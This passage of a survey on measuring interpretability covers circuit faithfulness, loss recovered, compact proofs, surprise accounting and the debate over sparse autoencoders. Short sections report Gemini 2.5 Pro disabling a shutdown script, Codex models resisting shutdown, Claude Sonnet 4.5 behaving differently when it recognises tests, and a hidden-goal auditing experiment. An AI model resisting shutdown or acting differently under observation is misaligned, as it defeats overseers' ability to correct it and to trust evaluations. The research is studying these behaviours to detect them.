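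recovery = (M_patched − M_reference) / (M_target − M_reference)

M measures the behaviour, such as the strength of the preference for the right name. A score of 1 means the circuit restores all of the behaviour, and 0 means it restores none. The score can also go above 1 or below 0, because inserting only part of the activity may overshoot or push the model the wrong way. It becomes erratic when the two inputs give nearly the same result, because the denominator is then close to zero.

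*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) returns to the name task, and negative faithfulness scores are common in its results. The study used an automatic search to find a circuit for each of several versions of the task, kept 5% of the model's connections each time, and scored the circuits on their own versions and on others. A circuit found on sentences with the names in the order Mary, John, John scored −0.12 on sentences in that order and 0.20 on sentences in the order John, Mary, John. A circuit found on sentences about three people scored −0.85 on sentences of that kind. On the standard two-person sentences, the circuit found on those sentences scored 0.07, while one from a different domain scored 0.42.

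The results show how much a score can depend on the wording of the test sentences. They don't establish that GPT-2 lacks a stable mechanism for the task, because none of these circuits is Wang and colleagues', and another search method or a larger circuit might do better. Barez and colleagues treat stability as a separate requirement, meaning that a finding should hold when the inputs are paraphrased or the random seed is changed. They also write that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

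### Scoring an explanation by the predictions it allows

A circuit score tests a set of components, so it can be high even if nobody can follow the explanation. A simulation score tests how well a reader can use an explanation to make predictions. The explanation is usually a short description of one unit inside the model, such as "active on years". The reader, who may be a person or another language model, sees the description but not the unit, and guesses how active the unit will be at each word of a new text. The score is typically the correlation between the guesses and the unit's real activity, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

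Suppose a text has ten words, and the unit is active on "1987" and "2012" and inactive on the rest. A reader given the description "active on numbers" would pick those two words but also "40" and "7". If activity is either on or off, the correlation between the reader's predictions and the unit's activity is 0.61. With the description "active on years", the reader would score 1. Accuracy would be a poor substitute for correlation here, because the reader who expected numbers is right on eight of the ten words, and so is someone who has no description and always guesses "inactive".

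Barez and colleagues propose a similar measure for predictions about the whole model's behaviour. They subtract what the reader could have done anyway:

explanation utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

The subtraction matters because some systems are easy to predict even without an explanation. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned* (Popowski et al., 2026) asked people to predict what various algorithms would do. Participants were right 85% of the time for algorithms that met all three conditions in the title, which concern how easily a person can form an accurate mental picture of the algorithm. They were right 54% of the time for the others, and for most of those they did little better than the baseline. Because success depends so much on the kind of algorithm, a raw success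 rate is a poor measure of how good an explanation was.

Barez and colleagues define a corresponding score for changing a model, called debugging utility, which is the share of errors that people fix with the explanation minus the share they fix without it. A fix can also break something else, so the survey includes specificity, which is an intervention's effect on the target behaviour divided by its total effect on the target and a set of control behaviours. If an edit shifts the target by 3 units and two control behaviours by half a unit each, its specificity is 3 / (3 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 0.75.

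Studies with human readers come closest to measuring what people want from an explanation, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers use them less than they might. The results also depend on who the readers are. An explanation that an interpretability researcher finds clear may be useless to a doctor, and vice versa.

### Loss recovered

Many interpretability methods replace part of a model's internal activity with a simplified version. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a small separate network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large stock. Researchers try to name these features. Loss recovered measures how much of the model's performance remains when the rewritten activity replaces the original.

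A language model's loss is its average error in predicting the next word. More exactly, it is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, so lower is better. The score compares the loss of the original model, the loss with the replacement, and the loss after researchers ablate the activity, which means wiping it out:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_replaced) / (L_ablated − L_original)

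If the loss is 9.0 with the activity wiped out, 3.6 with the replacement and 3.0 in the original model, the score is (9.0 − 3.6) / (9.0 − 3.0) = 5.4 / 6.0 = 0.90.

With a score of 0.90, the replacement still cuts the probability that the model typically gives the right word by almost half, from about 5.0% (a loss of 3.0) to about 2.7% (a loss of 3.6). The score is high because the comparison is with a badly damaged model, whose loss of 9.0 means it typically gives the right word about one chance in 8,000. A model can close much of the gap between 9.0 and 3.0 just by learning which words are common and which tend to follow each other, so the last tenth of the gap may contain most of what makes the model useful.

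The average can also hide the complete disappearance of a rare ability. Suppose one word in a hundred depends on arithmetic, and the replacement raises the loss on those words from 1 to 10 without affecting the others. The average loss rises by only 0.09, to 3.09, and the score is 0.985. To notice the problem, a reader would need the raw increase in loss and separate tests of particular abilities. Barez and colleagues mention a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, SAEBench, that already combines such averages with tests of whether an intervention has the intended effect.

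### Compact proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) measures understanding of a model by what that understanding allows someone to prove. Running a model on every input in a finite set proves its accuracy exactly, but the proof is very long and requires no understanding. Someone who knows how the model works can skip most of the cases. A shorter proof should therefore reflect better understanding, as long as it still guarantees a high accuracy.

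Gross and colleagues trained 151 very small models to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each model had one layer and one attention head, and each started from a different random seed. On average the models were right 99.92% of the time. The researchers studied how one model did the task, then confirmed the findings on the rest. The attention head gives each number a weight that grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, so the largest number dominates, and the head copies that number to the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the researchers removed the part of the attention calculation that depends on order, accuracy changed only from 99.92% to 99.93%.

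They used this knowledge to write 102 strategies for proving statements of the form "this model's average accuracy is at least b". Each strategy has a general argument that a certain computation always gives a valid lower bound, followed by a record of that computation on a particular model. The length of the proof is roughly the number of operations in the computation. Wherever the explanation doesn't cover some part of the model, the proof has to assume that this part behaves in the most damaging way possible. Three of the strategies show the trade-off:

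| Proof | Knowledge of the model | Operations (rounded) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The model's separate paths, and the unimportance of order | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | More of how those paths work | 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof is shorter still but guarantees only 70% accuracy for models that are almost always right. A variant of the sub-cubic proof without one technical refinement is about as long but guarantees only 35%, so proofs of similar length can guarantee very different levels of accuracy.

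Gross and colleagues also measured how much of each model a proof treats as unknown, and found that shorter proofs left less unexplained. They report what they call suggestive evidence that a more faithful explanation gives a better guarantee at a given proof length. They repeated the work on 604 more models whose inputs were lists of other lengths. All of these are toy models, though, and the method has a problem that gets worse as models get larger. Trained networks contain small irregularities that look like noise. These mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof can't assume that, so it has to allow for the worst case in each component. These allowances accumulate until the guarantee is worthless.

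### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported the work on compact proofs, doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC argues that proof is too strict a standard because it must account for every way in which parts of a network might interact. ARC prefers a "heuristic explanation", which assumes that the parts act independently unless someone has identified structure that links them. Mathematicians reason this way when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, which nobody has proved. ARC reports that a heuristic explanation estimated the largest-number model's accuracy much more closely than the proven bounds did.

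Since a heuristic explanation isn't a proof, it needs its own measure of quality. ARC's measure is surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Both terms measure surprise in bits. An event with probability p has log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads has one bit. The surprise of the explanation counts the patterns it relies on that might easily have failed to hold. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the model's behaviour still is to someone who knows those patterns.

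ARC's example is a logic circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each output is as uncertain as a coin toss, so the total is 256 bits. Noting that the final gate is an OR and not an AND adds one bit of explanation. An OR gate outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits, and the total falls to 107.25. The NOT gates in the top half of the circuit also correspond to those in the bottom half in a regular way. Noting this adds 15 bits of explanation and removes about 15 bits of surprise, so the total only falls to 107.17. Finally, every AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other, which takes 7 bits to note. The bottom half therefore always outputs the opposite of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE. No surprise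 remains, and the total is 1 + 15 + 7 = 23 bits.

The final explanation depends on the step about the NOT gates, but that step lowered the total by less than a tenth of a bit. A researcher who judged each step only by the score might well have abandoned it.

The same accounting works when an explanation is sometimes wrong. Suppose a model gives 1,000 yes-or-no outputs, and an explanation that costs 150 bits predicts 98% of them correctly. If the explanation also says how reliable it is, the remaining surprise is:

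20 × log₂(1/0.02) + 980 × log₂(1/0.98) ≈ 113 + 29 ≈ 141 bits (before rounding, 141.4)

The total for the imperfect explanation is about 291 bits. A lookup table that lists every output leaves nothing unexplained but takes 1,000 bits, assuming that yes and no are equally likely, so the imperfect explanation is much better by this measure. ARC still accepts a lookup table if the network has simply memorised facts and no explanation has a lower total.

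In the 1,000-output example, an explanation's complexity is the length of its description, which only approximates ARC's measure. The shortest description of the logic circuit's outputs is "always TRUE", which takes almost no bits but doesn't explain why these particular gates produce that result. ARC wants the explanation to derive the outputs from the gates, and it counts bits for each coincidence in the gates that the derivation uses. The number of bits also depends on what someone would have expected beforehand, so noticing the final OR adds one bit only if AND and OR were equally likely. ARC describes its formula as very similar to the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians use to penalise a model for each extra parameter.

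### Tiny models that nobody can explain

ARC also uses surprise accounting to define full understanding. Training selects one set of parameters out of a great many, and this selection can be measured in bits. ARC considers a model fully understood if the total surprise of its explanation is no larger than that number of bits.

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) applies this standard to models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, whereas GPT-2 small has more than 100 million. ARC has worked mostly on models that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest.

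The smallest of the three models that ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters and takes two numbers as input. It is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. ARC's explanation relies on the signs and sizes of the parameters (14 bits), comparisons between pairs of coefficients in four regions of the input (4 bits), and two pairs of coefficients being almost exactly equal (22 bits). These total 40 bits, which is plausibly as much as training put in, so ARC is fairly comfortable claiming full understanding. It makes the same claim less confidently for a 32-parameter model that takes three numbers.

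ARC has so far been unable to fully explain a 432-parameter model that reads ten numbers. The model has 16 internal units, and ARC worked out approximately what five of them do. One, for instance, tracks the largest number before the most recent one. The researchers used this idea to build a model by hand that is right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained model. But most of the other 11 units have dense connections, and the researchers couldn't match most of the trained model's units to parts of the handmade one, so building a more accurate model did not show them how the trained one solves the task.

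Because full understanding is so hard to reach, ARC now mostly uses an easier test. Researchers usually estimate a model's accuracy by running it on random inputs and counting the errors. ARC instead tries to derive the accuracy from the parameters, and checks whether this gives a more accurate estimate for the same amount of computation. For the 10-parameter model, a handful of operations gave an estimate that would otherwise have taken tens of thousands of runs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates how large the advantage could be. If a disaster requires three independent failures, each with a one-in-a-million chance, knowing this structure reduces the number of runs needed to estimate the risk from about 10¹⁸ to about three million.

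ARC conjectures that, given suitable advice about a network's structure, such a derivation can always at least match random sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) provides some support for this in untrained networks with random parameters, four hidden layers and 256 units per layer. The best algorithms estimated the networks' average output more accurately than sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, and sometimes reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computing. But these algorithms depend on the parameters being random, and extending them to trained networks is an open problem. ARC says that merely matching sampling on the 432-parameter model would be a major breakthrough.

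### Good scores without understanding

Researchers can raise a circuit's faithfulness score by making the circuit bigger. The whole model, treated as a circuit of itself, is perfectly faithful and complete and fails only on minimality. Researchers can also try several sets of test sentences and report the best. Barez and colleagues complain that papers often show results only on carefully selected examples, and that researchers pay more attention to whether people find an explanation clear than to whether it is true of the model, which rewards explanations for being persuasive.

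Simulation scores are just as sensitive to the choice of text. In a passage whose only numbers are years, the explanations "active on numbers" and "active on years" would both earn a perfect score. An explanation can also score perfectly for a unit that has no effect on the rest of the model, because the test doesn't involve switching the unit off to see what changes.

The easiest way to inflate a loss-recovered score is to wipe out the activity with a method that produces a high loss. Barez and colleagues list zeros, averages and random noise as options. If zeros give a loss of 9.0 and averages give 5.0, the replacement in the earlier example scores 0.90 with zeros and 0.70 with averages. An exact copy of the original activity would score 1.0 without explaining anything, so the score is meaningful only alongside a measure of how simple the replacement is.

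A valid proof is much harder to fake, but it guarantees only what the theorem states. Gross and colleagues' theorem covers average accuracy when every list of four numbers is equally likely. A developer could choose a property that is easy to prove and ignore the dangerous ones.

Surprise accounting depends on researchers counting honestly. A researcher who tries 1,000 possible patterns and reports only the one that held has left about ten bits out of the count. ARC points out that an explanation can do well in the comparison with sampling just by stating the answer. To prevent this, ARC requires good answers, on average, to many randomly chosen questions about the same network. Even then, the explanation might be as large as the network and just as hard to read. ARC accepts this because it wants an algorithm to use the explanation, so a perfect result on its test might not improve anyone's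 understanding of the network.

ARC has also turned the problem into a public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, with a prize pool of at least $100,000 for the later rounds. The contest gives researchers a common task for measuring one kind of understanding, though for now entrants work on random, untrained networks.

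## The dispute over understanding and usefulness in interpretability

Faithfulness, loss recovered and surprise accounting all measure how well an explanation fits a model. In 2025 several leading interpretability researchers began to judge their methods by whether they beat simpler methods at a practical task, such as spotting dangerous requests. Others still think the field should try to explain models as completely as it can, and expect practical uses to follow.

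Understanding and usefulness are closer as standards than they sound. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach other practical goals. By that definition, an explanation that never becomes useful isn't understanding. People disagree about how soon an explanation must become useful, and whether it must let them do more than they could without any explanation. Most of the evidence concerns one tool, the sparse autoencoder.

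### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons in a language model tend to respond to several unrelated things, so a list of what each neuron does explains little. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find better units, namely the features into which it rewrites a layer's activity. Its training minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

Here x is the original activity as a list of numbers, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and λ is the penalty for each active feature. Nobody specifies the features in advance. Researchers look afterwards at the texts that activate a feature and name it, for example "question marks". Many hoped that these features would be the concepts the model itself uses.

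Both parts of the loss are easy to measure, so researchers competed to lower the reconstruction error for a given number of active features. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on SAEs. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) describes measuring progress this way as a tactical mistake. The team's new designs reduced the error, but the researchers couldn't say what a smaller error meant or how small it needed to be.

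A later experiment supports that doubt. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four leading designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. Real models may differ from the artificial data, but a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features.

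### Detecting harmful requests

Real models have no list of true features to check an SAE against, so the DeepMind team chose a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on using SAEs to detect whether a user is asking for help with something harmful. Their baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number in a layer's activity by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. They compared it with a classifier that worked the same way but could use only a few SAE features.

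The team expected the SAE classifier to do better than a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe can use everything in the layer, including accidental patterns in the training data, whereas a classifier that uses a handful of meaningful features should pick up fewer of those patterns. They trained on about 4,000 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources, with disguises absent from the training prompts. Some harmful requests came with instructions meant to trick the model into answering, and some harmless ones looked harmful because they asked the model to repeat a nasty sentence in capitals.

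The linear probe's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the new ones. A classifier with a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training prompts. Classifiers with five or more features came close to the probe, but their AUROC fell more than the probe's on the new prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

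The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activity. This lowered the probe's score by less than 0.001 on the training prompts but by 0.048 on the new ones, so the SAE had discarded information that mattered mainly in unfamiliar cases.

SAEs did help the researchers find flaws in the training data. When they looked for features that separated their two sources of training prompts, one of the best responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a classifier could have done well just by detecting them. The researchers cleaned up such differences between the sources before the main comparison. This also helped the linear probe, so its score partly reflects what they had learned from the SAEs.

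But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could detect such giveaways about as well. It also compared the two kinds of classifier on many datasets, and according to Smith and colleagues, the SAE versions won only rarely, mostly when many of the labels were wrong. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues describe being repeatedly "tricked by promising results for SAEs" that disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline. They had wanted SAEs to win, which makes the negative result more credible.

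The DeepMind team then gave SAE research a lower priority. They wrote that their own experiment alone wouldn't have justified this, but that other groups had found similar failures when using SAEs to steer models or make them forget things.

### Steering and the shared benchmarks

Researchers can steer a model by changing its internal activity while it runs, for example by adding a direction associated with politeness. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) reports that on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark that compares steering methods, prompting and fine-tuning often work better than interpretability methods. This is in one respect worse for interpretability than the probing result, because a linear probe at least reads the model's internal activity, while writing a prompt requires no knowledge of it.

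Two other benchmarks mainly help researchers compare interpretability methods. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) scores how well a method finds the components responsible for a behaviour and how well it locates a particular variable in the model, such as the carried digit in an addition. SAEBench scores SAEs on several tests besides reconstruction. One of these tests measures unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model, and began as a separate study.

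MIB gave researchers the first common way to compare methods for each of its two tasks. But a method can rank first among interpretability methods and still perform worse than a well-written prompt. Orgad and colleagues call comparing interpretability methods only with each other "grading on a curve", and they want prompting and fine-tuning included as baselines.

Scores internal to the field can also rise without any gain in understanding. Researchers often rate an SAE by how easy its features are to explain on average. Suppose 1,000 of its 100,000 features do all the reconstruction and no one can interpret them, while each of the others responds to one specific pair of words. Then 99% of the features are easy to explain, yet the SAE reveals almost nothing about the model. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case of this kind and recommend giving more weight to features that are active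 more often.

### Whether the probing test was fair

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disputed what the harmful-request experiment had tested. He argued that even an SAE that broke a model's activity perfectly into understandable concepts might not produce a classifier that generalises better, because he saw no strong reason to expect that restricting a classifier to a few concepts would help. He thinks a fairer test would let people read the features and discard the irrelevant ones. He and his colleagues had done this with a classifier that was supposed to identify people's professions from their biographies but relied partly on gender. They removed the gender features without any labelled data that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too.

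Nanda replied that probing was only part of his evidence, that other practical tests had also failed, and that the few successes seemed contrived. If SAEs were as good as people had hoped, he wrote, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases".

Marks accepted much of this but drew a broader conclusion. When a non-interpretability method wins at a task, he takes it as evidence that the field as a whole is less necessary than people thought. He still expects interpretability to be valuable where no available data can separate a good mechanism from a bad one. For instance, a model that reports what it believes and a model that reports what its user believes will give the same answers whenever the two beliefs agree. Another participant doubted that data separating such mechanisms would often be lacking if developers put as much effort into creating it as into interpretability.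 This disagreement is about future models, so none of the 2025 benchmarks can settle it.

### The pragmatic programme

Nanda and colleagues now organise their research around a North Star, their term for a goal that would help make very advanced AI safe. They track progress towards it with a proxy task, an objective test on current models. They try the simplest methods first and develop new ones only when those fail.

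Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activity associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. This method didn't require a complete account of the model, and SAEs did no better despite years of work on them.

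But the 8% figure is reliable only if subtracting the direction removed awareness of the test and did nothing else. If the direction also contained something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it might have caused the misbehaviour. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this happened, but they list it as something to check. Lindsey's team also found several other directions that stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it misbehave. Deciding which result to trust requires some knowledge of the mechanism, so this success for the pragmatic approach also shows why someone might want a fuller explanation.

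In another case, the DeepMind team investigated a model's behavior without needing to look inside it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in a test environment and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. But another group found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with such an instruction.

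### The ambitious programme

In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda explained why he thinks the most ambitious vision of interpretability is probably dead. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was writing for himself rather than his employer, defends that vision in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), saying that reports of its death "have been greatly exaggerated". He wants to understand fully how neural networks work, and he sees progress in the simpler circuits researchers keep finding that pass rigorous tests of faithfulness. Goodfire, an interpretability company, takes a similar view in *On Optimism for Interpretability*.

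One of Gao's reasons is that knowing a mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is going on. The Sonnet tests illustrate this well, because a model that behaves well and a model that notices the test can produce identical results. The pragmatic reply is that Lindsey's team made progress on this problem with a very incomplete understanding.

A researcher commenting on Nanda and colleagues' post made another argument for ambition, which was that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before inventing them. Someone who accepts only projects with a clear path to usefulness within ten years would probably turn down such work. Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it the field needs. They mainly argue that researchers already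 do too much of it because they enjoy it, though they admit that they find it hard to tell whether too many researchers are attempting complete reverse-engineering.

Their case against complete explanation is based on results so far. SAEs still leave large errors, and bigger SAEs keep finding concepts that smaller ones missed. Some components take over when others fail, as in GPT-2's name circuit, which makes experiments on the parts of a model hard to interpret. Nanda and colleagues suspect that networks contain some clear structure along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and that researchers have made progress only on the clear structure. ARC's difficulties with a model of only 432 parameters are consistent with this view.

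Researchers can safely ignore the messy part of a model that a partial explanation leaves out if that part only makes ordinary answers slightly better. But if a rare and dangerous behaviour depends on it, a pragmatic team could succeed at all its proxy tasks and still miss the danger. Gao's programme would be more likely to catch such a behaviour, provided that complete explanations of large models are possible.

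### The return of benchmark-chasing

Critics also worry that the pragmatic programme repeats the mistakes of leaderboards. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to a plan that keeps interpretability tools but judges them by a chosen practical metric. Nanda and colleagues illustrate the same danger with a lie detector that responds only when a model has written "I should lie now". It would get a perfect score on a test full of such statements but miss any model that lied without writing one.

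They recommend that researchers keep looking for ways a task could diverge from the goal, and replace the task when it does. They also look at how someone arrived at a result. In one project, researchers used an SAE to find features that seemed to indicate whether a model knew facts about a person or thing. Steering with these features made the model invent facts about people or things it didn't know, or answer "I don't know" to easy questions. A researcher trying to make a model say "I don't know" could find many directions that do so. This result was more convincing because the search that found the features had nothing to do with refusing to answer.

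Lindsey is more cautious about objective tasks. He finds them useful as a final check but not very helpful during research. His team usually follows its curiosity until it understands what is happening. Nanda and colleagues consider the team unusually successful, though they attribute some of that success to early access to new models.

The pragmatic side can also point out that SAE researchers were already optimizing for a benchmark when they competed on reconstruction error. Replacing that metric with a task people care about seems like an improvement, even if it doesn't remove the problem.

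However, Nanda and colleagues allow researchers on exploratory projects to choose the proxy task after they have made a discovery. In the speech contests of the 1980s, DARPA fixed the test beforehand so that entrants couldn't choose one that suited them. Researchers who choose the task afterwards have little reason to distort their work to fit it, but they can try several tasks and report the one that worked. Outsiders also can't use tasks chosen this way to rank different groups. Someone still has to judge whether the task was a fair test, so this method is closer to organic evaluation than the emphasis on objective feedback suggests.

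### Standards proposed in 2026

Two position papers of May 2026 propose more general standards. Orgad and colleagues call interpretability work actionable if its insights guide decisions about something other than interpretability. They grade work on concreteness (how precisely it specifies an action) and validation (how well researchers have shown that the action works). They rate Wang and colleagues' work on the GPT-2 circuit low on both, but call such exploratory work essential to the field. Interpretability work has had practical influence. For example, the design of the Mamba architecture drew on the discovery of a mechanism that language models use to learn from examples in a prompt, and researchers extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

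Such examples are a small share of the literature. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who considered them insufficiently actionable. Orgad and colleagues partly blame incentives, because researchers can publish a new method without showing that anyone can use it. They contrast this with mainstream machine learning, where a new method has to show gains on established benchmarks, and they see the move from MNIST to ImageNet as a sign of maturity.

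Koch and Peterson blame much the same requirement for narrowing AI research. Orgad and colleagues try to avoid this by adding criteria, such as that a finding should carry over to other models and that a repair should leave unrelated abilities intact. They also accept David Bau's argument for curiosity-driven research, that nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful, and say that not all work must be actionable straight away. Reviewers may apply the standard more strictly, because checking whether a method beats a prompt is much easier than guessing what an idea will lead to.

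The other paper, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026), argues that interpretability claims would have to meet three conditions before interpretability could serve as a way of evaluating models. A claim must be falsifiable, meaning that a targeted test could prove it wrong. It must be reproducible, meaning that researchers find the same mechanism on repeated runs and slightly different inputs. It must also be predictive, meaning that it specifies what the model will do in new circumstances.

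The third condition matters because different explanations can fit the same data. Suppose that in a translation model's training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that a unit inside the model makes it choose the masculine form. The unit might represent doctors or it might represent men. Both explanations fit every training example, but they predict different behaviour for a sentence about a female doctor. Only the first would mean that the model infers gender from profession.

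Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods, and none meets all three conditions:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottlenecks | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck forces a model to base its answer on concepts that experts have defined, so a doctor can improve a diagnosis by correcting a concept the model got wrong when reading a knee X-ray. The attention method treats the words a model attends to as an explanation of its answer. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) fail on reproducibility partly because their features depend on the training text. In one study, researchers used chat data to identify a feature for refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over when the same model read web text.

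The ratings are expert judgements. Lee and colleagues don't explain how they reached them, and five of the twelve are "maybe". Isabelle Lee and Fazl Barez worked on both papers, so the papers aren't independent signs of a shift in opinion. Still, the low rating for SAEs agrees with the experiments, and the relatively good rating for probing fits its success at detecting harmful requests.

### Finding a planted objective

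A 2025 experiment by Marks and others combines the two standards more directly. They fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, then had other researchers, who didn't know the goal, try to discover it. Because the organisers knew the right answer, an investigator couldn't succeed with an explanation that was only plausible. Nanda and colleagues regard the experiment as a proxy task that is really about understanding, and they count extracting a hidden goal among the successes of SAEs.

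The experiment was easier than a real investigation would be. The investigators had a dataset that included some of the obviously suspicious documents used to plant the goal, so they could make progress by searching the text. Marks himself reports that semantic search, which finds documents by meaning, was a good baseline. He concludes that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised. Nanda and colleagues still value the work but think it highly unclear whether the same approach would find a goal that nobody had planted. To measure how much access to the model's internals helps, researchers would have to withhold the suspicious documents and compare investigators who have that access with others who can only talk to the model.

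## Efficiency, generality, reproducibility and new ideas as measures

To measure how well they understand a model, researchers have to study its internals. Other measures don't require this. A method could count as an advance because it uses fewer resources than competing methods, because it learns unfamiliar tasks faster, or because other groups get the same results with it.

### Counting what a system costs

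Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, propose counting everything a system uses along with how well it performs. They list data, expert knowledge, software, hardware, human labour, computation, network use and time. For a single user, the value of a system can often be written as:

U = B(ψ) − Σ Cₓ(rₓ)

B(ψ) is the user's benefit from performance ψ, and Cₓ(rₓ) is the user's cost of spending an amount rₓ of resource x.

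Users value these things differently, so there is usually no single U for everyone. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues therefore fall back on the Pareto surface. A system is on this surface if no other system is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. A new system is an advance if it extends the surface. Suppose three new speech recognizers appear:

| System | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 recordings | Transcribed recordings needed for training |
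|---|---|---|---|
| Old record holder | 90% | $100 | 100,000 |
| A | 94% | $400 | 100,000 |
| B | 90% | $20 | 100,000 |
| C | 88% | $50 | 1,000 |

On a leaderboard, only A counts as an advance, because B ties the old record. If running cost also counts, A and B both extend the surface, but C doesn't, because B is cheaper and more accurate than C. Choosing A over B makes sense only for someone who would pay at least $95 per 1,000 recordings for each of the four extra percentage points. A court might pay that, but a student transcribing interviews probably wouldn't.

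C joins the surface once training data is counted as a measure. It should, because it might be the only option for a language with few transcribed recordings. But each added measure makes it easier for a system to be unbeaten on some combination of them, and with enough measures almost every system would count as an advance. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues exclude combinations that no user wants, which still requires someone to decide which users matter.

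They also give credit to some systems just below the surface. A single system can earn it for flexibility if it lets users choose how to trade accuracy against cost. A slightly worse system that works in a radically different way may be worth keeping for diversity, in case the dominant approach stalls. This directly addresses the monoculture that Koch and Peterson describe.

Some costs also recur with each user. If one speech recognizer costs $1 million to build and $50 per user to adapt, and a more general one costs $3 million to build and $1 per user to adapt, the first is cheaper for 1,000 users. For 100,000 users, the first costs $6 million in total and the more general one costs $3.1 million. A benchmark that tests each system once can't show this difference.

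Martínez-Plumed and colleagues applied the scheme to DeepMind's game-playing programs and found that AlphaZero was not on the surface for playing strength, computation and reliance on human players. They still call it a breakthrough because it played chess and shogi in addition to Go. Their three measures left out generality, which they concede nobody has a satisfactory way to measure.

### The price of a result

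Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, concentrate on computation. They use "Red AI" for research that in effect buys a better score with more computing power. In a sample of 60 papers from three leading conferences, between 75% and 90% of the papers at each conference aimed mainly at accuracy. To show where the expense comes from, they estimate the cost of a result R as:

Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H

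E is the computation needed to process one example, D is the size of the training dataset, and H is the number of experiments with different settings. If a team doubles the computation per example, uses ten times as much data and tries 100 settings instead of 10, its result takes 200 times as much computation. Schwartz and colleagues say the equation is a simplification. For instance, it leaves out how many times the model goes through the data.

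"Green AI" recommends measuring efficiency by the number of floating point operations, which are basic additions and multiplications. Other measures are harder to compare between studies, because carbon emissions depend on the local power supply and running time depends on the machine. The operation count depends on neither, but it leaves out memory use, and a badly written program can perform far more operations than a good one for the same model.

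*HyperMixer* (2022) points out that a single figure for resource use is often ambiguous. In the example above, someone who reuses the finished model needs twice the resources per example but doesn't need the extra data and trials. H is the hardest part to check, because researchers often don't report how many experiments they ran.

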